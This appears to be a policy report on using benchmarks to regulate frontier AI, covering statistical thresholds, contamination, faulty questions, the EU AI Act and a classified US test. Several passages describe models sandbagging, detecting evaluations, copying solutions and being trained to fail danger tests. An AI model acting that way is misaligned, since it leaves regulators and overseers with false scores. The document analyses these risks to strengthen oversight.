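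METR suggests that frontier developers publish two figures. The first, an early-warning threshold, is a score below which the developer is confident that the model lacks the dangerous ability. The second, a hazardous capability indicator, is the developer's best estimate of what a model with that ability would score. The gap between them shows outsiders the margin the developer has chosen. Google DeepMind, which also runs early-warning evaluations, says it applies protections before a model reaches one of its critical capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025).

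Margins for progress and statistical error don't cover weak elicitation. If testers used a poor harness, more questions would give a more precise estimate of a score that was too low.

### A certificate for the failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a more formal way to decide whether an AI system is safe enough. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate, $\delta$, and the range of inputs that certification will cover. Then a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The system is certified only if this bound is no higher than $\delta$.

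One example is a test of an automatic braking system that has to recognise pedestrians. The test takes an image that the system classifies correctly and makes many altered copies, for instance with glare or a scratched lens. For each copy, it records the highest confidence the system gives to a wrong answer. It checks whether these figures follow a normal distribution and transforms them if they don't. It then uses the fitted curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer. The test repeats this process for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

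The division into two stages is the most useful part of the proposal. Deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement, which Levy and Perl compare to choosing a speed limit. Under their framework, the authority must make that judgement publicly before anyone tests the system, which would fill the gap that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks. Anyone can later repeat the test against the same $\delta$ and show that a certificate was wrong. The tester also doesn't need access to the system's internal workings.

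The statistics are less convincing. For the braking system, Levy and Perl take $\delta=10^{-9}$ per hour from aviation and calculate the sampling margin $t$ with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that holds for any distribution of bounded results. For $n$ samples and an error probability of $\alpha$, it gives

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Reducing the margin to $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence requires about $2.3\times10^{18}$ samples, which would take a computer testing a billion images per second more than 70 years. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is very conservative, but even an exact calculation would require 4.6 billion independent tests with no failures.

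Fitting a normal curve to each image's results reduces the number of altered copies needed. But a probability of $10^{-9}$ is about six standard deviations from the average, where there are almost no test results to check the curve against. In experiments on language models with random typing errors, the method's estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true figures. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is more than a million times larger than $10^{-9}$.

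The language model results often failed the check for a normal distribution as well, in which case the method offers no formal guarantee. Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the check succeeds, and stating which inputs the certificate leaves out. This would be risky for a dangerous-capability test, because attackers could use those inputs.

The braking example is a proof of concept, and certifying a real deployed system remains future work. A regulator could still adopt the first stage now, with a less demanding $\delta$ and ordinary confidence bounds.

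### Whether test cases resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test cases are a representative sample of what will happen in use. For braking, glare and lens scratches occur more or less at random, so engineers can estimate how often a car will meet them. Levy and Perl weight the failure rate for each condition by how often it occurs:

$$P_{\text{total}}\approx\sum_i \omega_i P(\text{failure}\mid\varepsilon_i)$$

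where $\varepsilon_i$ is a condition such as glare and $\omega_i$ is its frequency.

Attackers choose their inputs, so these frequencies don't apply to attacks. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to 0.1% of plainly worded requests and 20% of requests that use a jailbreak. If 1% of the test requests use a jailbreak, the overall rate is about 0.3%, and the model meets a limit of 1%. But an attacker who always uses the jailbreak succeeds 20% of the time. Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from their method for this reason. A safeguard test should have a separate limit for the most effective known attack, however rare it is in ordinary use.

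Capability tests have a similar problem. Suppose that in the earlier example, 180 of the 200 questions covered routine knowledge and 20 covered the bottleneck. The model's 88 correct answers could have included 74 routine questions and 14 bottleneck ones. Its overall score would be 44%, but it would have scored 70% on the questions that matter most. Adding more routine questions would narrow the confidence interval around the overall score while making that score more misleading.

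The threshold should therefore apply to the bottleneck questions alone, and the test needs enough of them to support a decision. With 20 such questions, the regulator could conclude with 95% confidence that a model's true score was below 50% only if the model scored about 30% or less.

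## Keeping the benchmark valid after it becomes a rule

A threshold that is right when a law takes effect can be wrong a year later, even if the questions stay the same. The questions may leak into training data, models may improve until nearly all of them get full marks, and companies may learn how to get the score they want. Reviewers may also discover that some questions were faulty from the start. The European Commission's *AI benchmarking* (2025) summarises a review of about 110 studies on such shortcomings. Someone therefore has to maintain the benchmark, and the best evidence of the problems they will face comes from mathematics and programming tests. These tests measure general ability rather than danger, but researchers have examined them more closely than any danger test.

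### Questions that leak

A contaminated model was trained on the test questions or their answers, so its score partly reflects memorisation. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was especially vulnerable to contamination because each problem comes from a real bug in open-source software, and the original programmers' fixes are also online.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tested for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each problem and its official solution, then had it question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much detail they revealed, and in the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the official solution or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's model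 did so from a task's ID alone.

Reciting an answer proves that a model saw it in training, but a model that can't recite an answer may still have learned from it, so the keeper should also compare scores on old and new questions. OpenAI's second version of ExploitBench, built from flaws published between June and August 2026, allows this comparison. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 39% on it, down from 100% on the original.

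Some of that fall may be due to harder questions. To estimate how much, the keeper can run a model whose training ended before either set of flaws became public. If that model's score fell by 40 points, for example, memorisation would account for roughly 21 of the 61 points Astra lost. The estimate is rough because harder questions don't lower every model's score by the same amount.

Held-out questions allow a more direct check. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, is a collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI funded it and could see 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, the hardest part, while Epoch held out the other 20. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once in two runs, five of them held out. It therefore solved 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI could see. This gives no sign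 that access helped, though eight successes are too few to rule out a small advantage.

In a test for dangerous capabilities, the gap could also run the other way. A developer who wants a low score could train a model to fail the questions it has seen, and the model would then do better on the held-out ones. The held-out score is the one to trust in either case. Hobbhahn and colleagues would ban training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to expose offenders.

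Held-out questions pass through the developer's servers if the model runs there. The benchmark's keeper should run the model on its own computers where possible, and otherwise treat the questions as exposed. For material that has to circulate, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, which are unique markers that let developers find test files and remove them from training data.

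### The fourteen-month life of a hard test

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% in a single run. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set, which corresponds to 40 of its 41 private problems. OpenAI described the test as saturated, and QbitAI reported that Epoch agreed after Astra solved the last remaining problem that no AI had previously solved.

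Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the EU treat a benchmark as saturated only when the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum. Under that definition, Astra's score alone would not make Tier 4 saturated. Tier 4 has 41 problems, so one mistake lowers a score by 2.4 points, and all three models would need perfect scores. A dangerous-capability test with so few problems needs a different rule, such as replacing the test once it no longer shows the differences between models that the regulator has to measure.

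Saturation is less of a problem for a single threshold than for a ranking. A model that scores 98% is clearly above a 50% threshold, even if many others are too. But if a law sets a second threshold for a more dangerous capability, as Anthropic's policy does for novel biological weapons, regulators can't tell which models have crossed it from a benchmark on which every leading model has already reached the top of the scale.

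Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, combine saturation and contamination in a formula for how much a benchmark reveals about the best models:

$$B=\sum_j \omega_j\,\phi(\theta_j-c)\,(1-z_j)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the difficulty of question $j$, $c$ is the ability of the best models, and $\omega_j$ is the question's weight. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty and ability match. Exposure, $z_j$, runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers can fully predict. The formula is theoretical, but it implies that fresh questions of the same difficulty reduce only exposure. As $c$ rises, whoever maintains the benchmark also needs to add harder questions.

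Few people can write difficult test questions, and Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to rise faster and faster. On one platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation, the pay premium for the hardest quarter of tasks was about 28 percentage points above that for the easiest quarter. These tasks were in law, medicine, engineering and finance, so they are indirect evidence about the cost of testing for dangerous capabilities. Still, a regulator would be unwise to assume that the second version of a test will cost no more than the first.

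Another way to get hard questions is to use unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, asks models to settle 68 open mathematical conjectures and write the proofs in a language that a computer can check. Astra scored 3%. Nobody has the answers, so they can't leak, and there is no answer key that could contain errors. A hacking test can similarly use software with no known flaws, provided that someone reports any the model finds. A weapons test can't use unsolved problems, because a correct answer would itself be a new hazard.

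### Faulty questions

Three audits have found errors on a scale that would be hard to defend in court.

| Benchmark | What the reviewers examined | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | 42% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 often failed | At least 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 public tasks | About 30% |

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flagged problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed across the whole collection.

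The SWE-bench Verified figure needs more care because OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one. In 35.5% of these problems, the automatic checks were too strict, for example requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. In another 18.8%, they tested for features that the problem did not describe. The audit found faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and this ceiling may explain much of that apparent slowdown.

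A model can score above such a ceiling if it has memorised relevant material from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its written reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. The benchmark's keeper could leave a few unanswerable questions in the test, unscored, to help detect contaminated models.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks, while panels of five engineers found 249. Some of these tasks had checks so lenient that incomplete fixes passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent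 of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

Similar faults would matter more in a legal test because its threshold is a fixed number. After Epoch's corrections, FrontierMath scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Stable rankings reassure someone comparing models, but they don't help a regulator if the errors had kept every model below the legal threshold. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. If all 19 errors had made the scoring program reject a right answer, a perfect model would have scored 62%, so a duty that began at 70% would never have applied to anyone.

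Checks that are too lenient inflate scores, which could impose duties on a harmless model. An audit limited to the questions models fail, as OpenAI's first one was, will miss most of these lenient checks. The benchmark's keeper should also audit a random sample of the questions models pass.

### When the score becomes a target

A benchmark with legal force is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose two models could each do 60% of the tasks in a hacking test. One developer leaves its model alone, while the other trains its model to give poor answers to anything worded like the test. The first model now scores 60% and the second 40%, and the difference comes only from that training. The second developer had no reason to do this before the score had legal consequences.

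A company can also try to influence the design of the benchmark itself. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies have more reason to do this as the stakes rise, and that they are most likely to do it through the choice of questions. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a developer would push to include tasks that its models fail and to retire the ones they pass early. Each update gives companies another chance to do this, so they should be able to report errors but not vote on which questions stay.

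Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product built to pass a regulator's test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting the cars with software that detected an official emissions test, partly from the position of the steering wheel. The cars ran their emission controls fully only during the test, and on the road they produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the excess emissions the year before by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving.

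The comparison with AI holds in several respects. The emissions test followed a fixed, well-known routine, so software could detect it, and a good result was worth a lot of money. AI models can also detect that they are being tested, and Bengio and colleagues report that this evaluation awareness has become more common. The remedy also applies to AI, at least in part, because the benchmark's keeper can vary the test and examine the model again after release.

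Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, and investigators could look for that code. A model can learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it, and it contains no equivalent code to find. A law that covered only deliberate cheating would leave that model's low score in place.

Road tests of car emissions also have no good equivalent for AI models. Any drive produces exhaust to measure, but years of ordinary use may reveal nothing about whether a model could help with a biological weapon. Cheating is also easier for a model, because it can get a low danger score just by failing the tasks. Volkswagen's cars had to run cleanly for the length of the test, which took some engineering.

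### Secret questions and public procedures

SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath show the drawbacks of publishing a benchmark's problems and of keeping them private. The SWE-bench Verified problems were public, so outsiders could audit them, but models could also be trained on them. Epoch kept nearly all of FrontierMath private, which protected it from training, but Tier 4 was in use for eleven months before Epoch published the corrections.

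Esposito and Zhang propose keeping the live questions secret and publishing the procedures. The public would know who runs the test, how the keeper chooses question-writers, how it checks for contamination and when it retires questions. They also want anyone who uses a benchmark to claim compliance to disclose the test's range of difficulty and the date of its last substantial update.

This makes favouritism easier to spot, but it would not have revealed any wrong answers in FrontierMath. Someone outside the keeper's staff has to see the questions to find such errors. A regulator could appoint reviewers under confidentiality rules and have them solve a sample without the answer key. It could also publish questions after retiring them, so that outsiders could check old decisions. Retired weapons questions may still be hazardous and should go only to vetted reviewers.

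OpenAI's work on SWE-Bench Pro showed that AI agents make audits cheaper, although the agents found fewer faults than the human engineers did. For a secret test of dangerous capabilities, the auditing model would have to run on the test holder's computers, or the audit could leak the questions. The model might also refuse to read them.

### Danger tests as training material

Someone could use a published test of dangerous capabilities to make a model more dangerous. Questions like WMDP's may be of little help to them, because they leave out the most hazardous knowledge. The scoring is more useful, because anyone training a model for attacks could run the test on each version and keep the one that scores highest.

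Agent tests are the most useful benchmarks for someone who wants to train a model to have dangerous capabilities. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and a hacking test that automatically checks whether an attack worked provides that reward. CyberGym, for example, could be used to train models as well as test them.

However, skilled attackers already have published flaws and old competition exercises to train on, and defenders need public tests. WMDP, for example, helped its designers develop their unlearning method. The sensible policy is probably to allow knowledge questions like WMDP's to be public, but to give only vetted testers access to automated environments that reward complete attacks.

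Some developers will train models on hacking tasks for defence. If such a model also scores higher on held-out questions, the ability is real, and the developer can't dismiss the result as contamination.

### A maintenance schedule

The six-monthly updates that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend would also cover the testing instructions. Vanschoren thinks safety benchmarks should probably follow the same timetable, with a group of experts from several fields adding new tests and retiring old ones. For a test with 200 live questions, the work might look like this.

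| When | What the keeper does |
|---|---|
| Before a question counts | Has two experts solve it independently, without the answer key |
| At every test | Records the version number and everyone who could have seen the questions |
| Every six months | Replaces 100 questions, reruns older models and audits a sample |
| Every year | Has outside reviewers examine the whole test and its retirement decisions |
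| At once | Withdraws any question that leaks or proves faulty, and recalculates past scores |

At this rate, each question stays in use for at most a year, a shorter time than Tier 4 lasted. The keeper needs 200 new questions a year, plus a reserve to replace any that leak. If these questions had errors as often as FrontierMath's did, 42 of every 100 would need correction or removal, so the check by two experts is necessary.

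A new version may be harder or easier than the last, and running old models on both measures the difference. Epoch reran a selection of notable models on its corrected set for this reason. If models scoring near a threshold of 50% average 50% on the old version and 44% on the new one, the equivalent threshold on the new version is 44%. The 100 questions that the two versions share provide a second check. Companies withdraw old models, so the keeper should include some that anyone can download, which it can store permanently.

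The threshold in a test for dangerous capabilities should change only if the test's difficulty changes or new evidence changes the estimate of harm. In their EU proposal, Hobbhahn and colleagues want the threshold to rise as models improve, because their test is meant to identify the most advanced ones. A danger test should not adopt this rule, because help with a weapon is no less dangerous when every model can give it.

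Version numbers matter when a correction moves a model across the threshold. Suppose repairing faulty questions raises a model's score from 47% to 53%, which is over the threshold. The earlier finding was wrong, even though the model has not changed. The developer's duties should begin a short notice period after the score is corrected, with no penalty for the time before.

The rules must also specify what happens when a test is retired before its replacement is ready. Developers whose models have already crossed the threshold should keep the same duties. Developers of new models with matching general ability should also have those duties until they can show, by other evidence, that their models lack the dangerous capability. Otherwise the law would stop covering new models just when they had become too capable for the old test.

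## How current law uses benchmarks

The EU and the United States both refer to benchmarks in their rules on frontier AI, but neither has published a test and a passing score that determine a company's obligations. EU officials weigh benchmark results alongside other evidence. The United States uses a secret test to determine which models come under a voluntary programme. China has published numerical pass marks, but they apply to the content of a model's answers, not its dangerous capabilities.

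### How the EU classifies models

The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that the model has these capabilities. The legal criterion is therefore capability, and a model trained with less compute could still qualify on its test results.

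The compute figure is much easier to apply than the capability definition, because the Act does not specify a benchmark or a score. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. On a strict reading, only the most capable model and any that equal it would qualify. To turn this definition into a usable test, an official would need something like the reference model that Hobbhahn and colleagues propose.

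Article 51 also requires the Commission to update the thresholds and add benchmarks when technology changes. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months, a period they can extend by three more. This is much quicker than amending the Act, but too slow for a test that needs new questions every six months. A delegated act could avoid the problem by setting only the subject and the threshold, and leaving the questions to whoever maintains the test.

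The Commission can also place a model in the class by its own decision, sometimes after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for this:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the size or quality of the training data;
- the training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations of the model's capabilities;
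- its reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex gives these criteria no weights, so a score alone, whether high or low, doesn't decide the outcome. This flexibility makes the annex a natural place for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge. The dual trigger that Vanschoren recommends would fit here because the annex doesn't limit officials to general tests. He also warns that a label applied too broadly would especially burden smaller companies.

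Benchmarks may also help a company get its model out of the systemic-risk class. A provider whose model passes the compute threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities would be obvious evidence. The provider has to substantiate the argument, which is appropriate because low scores are weak evidence that a model is safe.

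### The duty to evaluate

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce the risks. The Article sets no passing score, and a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities is not in itself a breach, but a provider that finds a serious risk and does nothing about it breaches its duty to reduce risks.

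The wording implies that standardised protocols exist, which is only partly true. Vanschoren lists several shared tools, including Inspect (AISI's software for running evaluations) and AILuminate (MLCommons' tests covering 12 hazards). AILuminate mixes public and private prompts to make cheating harder. He considers cybersecurity testing quite mature and manipulation testing still at an early stage. Common software makes a test easier to repeat, but regulators still have to decide which abilities to test for and what level of each is unacceptable.

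Until European standards are ready, providers can rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code, and the final version appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign that summer. Companies that do not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties.

The code requires evaluations of at least state-of-the-art quality for each of its four systemic risks. It accepts several methods, including benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies. But the evaluation must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, so a company can't comply by running only a fixed set of questions.

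It also sets three standards of scientific rigour. Internal validity means that the result reflects the model and not a fault in the test, so a score from a broken harness would fail. External validity means that the result is a good guide to what happens outside the test, so a multiple-choice quiz presented as proof of laboratory skill would probably fail. Reproducibility means that someone else could repeat the evaluation and get the same result.

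The rules on elicitation are more demanding. Testers must match what the relevant attackers could realistically get out of the model, give it tools like those it will have in use, and reduce the risk of sandbagging. This rules out the easiest way to get a low danger score, which is to ask each question once with a plain prompt. However, the code doesn't specify a number of attempts, a confidence level or a formula for scores close to a threshold.

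The code also does not set the thresholds. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable, be based at least partly on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. The signatory then decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. Two companies can therefore draw different conclusions from the same score and both follow the code. The vague thresholds that Stelling and colleagues found in company frameworks remain a problem, although the Commission can now ask a company to explain the thresholds it chose.

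### Comparison with a safe reference model

Benchmark scores have their most direct effect in the code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider that can show its new model to be no more dangerous than a safe reference model does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk. Three conditions apply to the new model:

- The provider foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
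- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- No known difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk.

The code allows small gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code appeared or have passed the full risk assessment. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no good reason to doubt its safety. Requiring a full assessment limits the gradual drift that could occur if each model served as the reference for the next. This safeguard is weaker for models that predate the code, which can qualify as references without that assessment.

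Hobbhahn and colleagues would use a reference model to bring models within the law, whereas the code uses one to relax a duty. An error in the code's comparison is more dangerous because it removes a check instead of adding one. The other two conditions provide some protection, because a provider can't rely on scores if it knows that the new model can now operate a computer, for example.

The phrase "negligible margin of error" is difficult to apply to short tests. Suppose two equally capable models each answer about half of 200 questions correctly. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

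$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.5\times0.5}{200}} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

With no allowance for error, the new model has roughly an even chance of scoring above the reference model on any one test. On six independent tests, it would stay at or below the reference on all of them less than 2% of the time. An allowance of two standard errors raises this to about 87%, but that allowance is 10 percentage points, which is sizeable. Reducing the allowance to 2 points would require about 5,000 questions per test. Comparing the two models' answers question by question would help reduce it, because many of the same questions would be hard for both.

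The rule therefore works best for a model that is clearly weaker than its reference model. Saturated benchmarks would make the rule too easy to satisfy, because strong models get similar scores on them even when their capabilities differ. The code's requirement for state-of-the-art benchmarks should exclude saturated ones, provided that the Commission checks which benchmarks companies choose.

### The Commission's powers

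The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. It can demand documents, including test results. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require the company to give access to the model through its online interface or to provide the source code.

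After an evaluation, the Commission can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. But no benchmark score triggers these measures automatically. Officials first have to give reasons, the company can respond, and the EU's Court of Justice can review a fine. This is sensible for tests with so many known weaknesses, because someone can correct a faulty result before it does much damage. It also makes the outcome harder for companies to predict than a published threshold would.

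### A classified benchmark in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence and code-breaking, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

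The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", organisations that the government helps to choose and that receive the model early so that they can strengthen their defences. The public may have to wait longer than the partners. An earlier version of the order had a 90-day period, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, said the shorter period let companies take part without delaying releases.

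The order bars reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence or permit to develop or release a model. It also gives developers no right they could enforce against the government in court. Legally, the NSA's score labels a model, and the developer chooses whether to cooperate.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Breaking Defense, points out that a company can decline to join the programme but cannot refuse the designation, which is based on a test it cannot see or contest. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored. Under the EU's rules, by contrast, a provider can argue against its model's classification, and much of the evidence comes from tests the provider has run itself.

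The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that dangerous models could escape review if their developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. It also warns that collecting sensitive model details in government systems would create a target for hackers. The order provides no new money, and Congress could still make some testing compulsory.

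### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House did not disclose the document, the measurements or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

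The White House told large developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). This reported exclusion is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most for these models, as nobody can recall them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director said at the end of that month that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but that he did not name the companies taking part.

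The non-profit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September to obtain the framework. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's complaint that the government has disclosed neither the participating companies nor the legal basis for the reviews. The two sides agreed in September on producing documents, but the administration then declined to release the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

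The government refused in a letter dated 30 October, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all in full. An index describes the records without revealing their contents.

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law and privileged communications |
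| A draft executive order from May, including discussion of legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 46 | National security, a cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

The messages listed in this index start on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was already clearing partners for early access before it had final rules. A complete testing standard of the kind NIST or McCaslin and colleagues describe would hardly fit in the framework's seven pages, though the framework may refer to longer technical documents.

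The legal position is unsettled, since Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds. Meanwhile, the administration has moved ahead with a separate voluntary accord on companies' internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the administration and the signatories set dates for the accord.

### How voluntary the programme is

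Several critics doubt that companies have a real choice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes the framework as voluntary in name only, and Conner (2026) also calls it de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. They base their case less on the order than on what the government did to Anthropic ten days after the President signed it.

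On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before it could export its Mythos and Fable models or let any foreign person use them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that the letter followed a warning from another American company. Researchers had apparently found a way around the safeguards that gave access to the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

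On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, another developer announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The directive had lasted less than three weeks, but other companies had seen what the government might do to a model it considered dangerous.

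The bar on mandatory licensing did not prevent any of this, because it applies only to section 3 of the order. The department relied instead on a 2018 export-control statute and its own regulations. Mayer Brown doubts that these gave it enough authority. The department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had concluded in three earlier opinions that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

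Just Security argues that an order setting up compulsory licensing without a statute behind it would soon fail in court. That may be correct, but a company with a model ready for sale can lose a lot of money before a court rules. A developer with a high score on the NSA's benchmark therefore has a strong reason to volunteer, regardless of the order's terms. The directive against Anthropic is evidence of pressure on companies in general, but not of how the NSA's threshold works, because nothing published shows that a benchmark score led to the directive.

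Mayer Brown suggests that the department could publish a control listing the technical features that cause concern. Developers would then at least know which thresholds mattered to the government. Because such a control would be binding, it would need a firmer legal basis and a better-tested benchmark than a voluntary programme.

### Secrecy and outside checks

The strongest argument for keeping the test secret is practical. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also prevents contamination and stops developers from preparing a model to fail the questions. According to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, a spokesperson said that the White House would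 not necessarily make even unclassified details public.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, and perhaps the exact threshold if publishing it would reveal what the government can defend against. They are much weaker reasons to hide the procedure, because an adversary would learn little from it. A public document could explain what kinds of ability the benchmark covers, who reviews the questions, how the agency treats uncertain scores and how a developer can ask for a retest.

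Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. She contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety, where regulators publish at least some of their criteria and courts or independent experts can later examine the records. She doubts that foreign governments would accept an American intelligence agency's judgement of which AI systems are safe to use.

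The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA Director's power both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it. The order is slightly ambiguous about whether the Director decides only the threshold or also each case, but Hickok also reads it as giving the Director both jobs. If one agency does both, an error in the benchmark could carry over unnoticed into every decision. The Director has to consult other agencies, including the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, so the federation overstates the problem when it claims that nobody with the relevant expertise could catch such errors. However, all of those agencies are in the executive branch.

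Errors stayed in FrontierMath for months even though Epoch AI had no reason to hide them, which supports the federation's concern. A classified test has fewer potential reviewers, and developers who can't see their results can't report that a correct answer was marked wrong.

The government's civilian testing centre no longer publishes its findings, which could have provided a public comparison. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), which also discussed the classified process, cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing. The centre's staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Critics fear political interference with the centre's results, while others think the connection could bring it more influence and money.

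### The proposal for independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists would keep the benchmark classified but add an assessor between the developers and the agencies that decide. It proposes using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These non-government organisations do long-term research for federal sponsors and already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience working with the agencies concerned.

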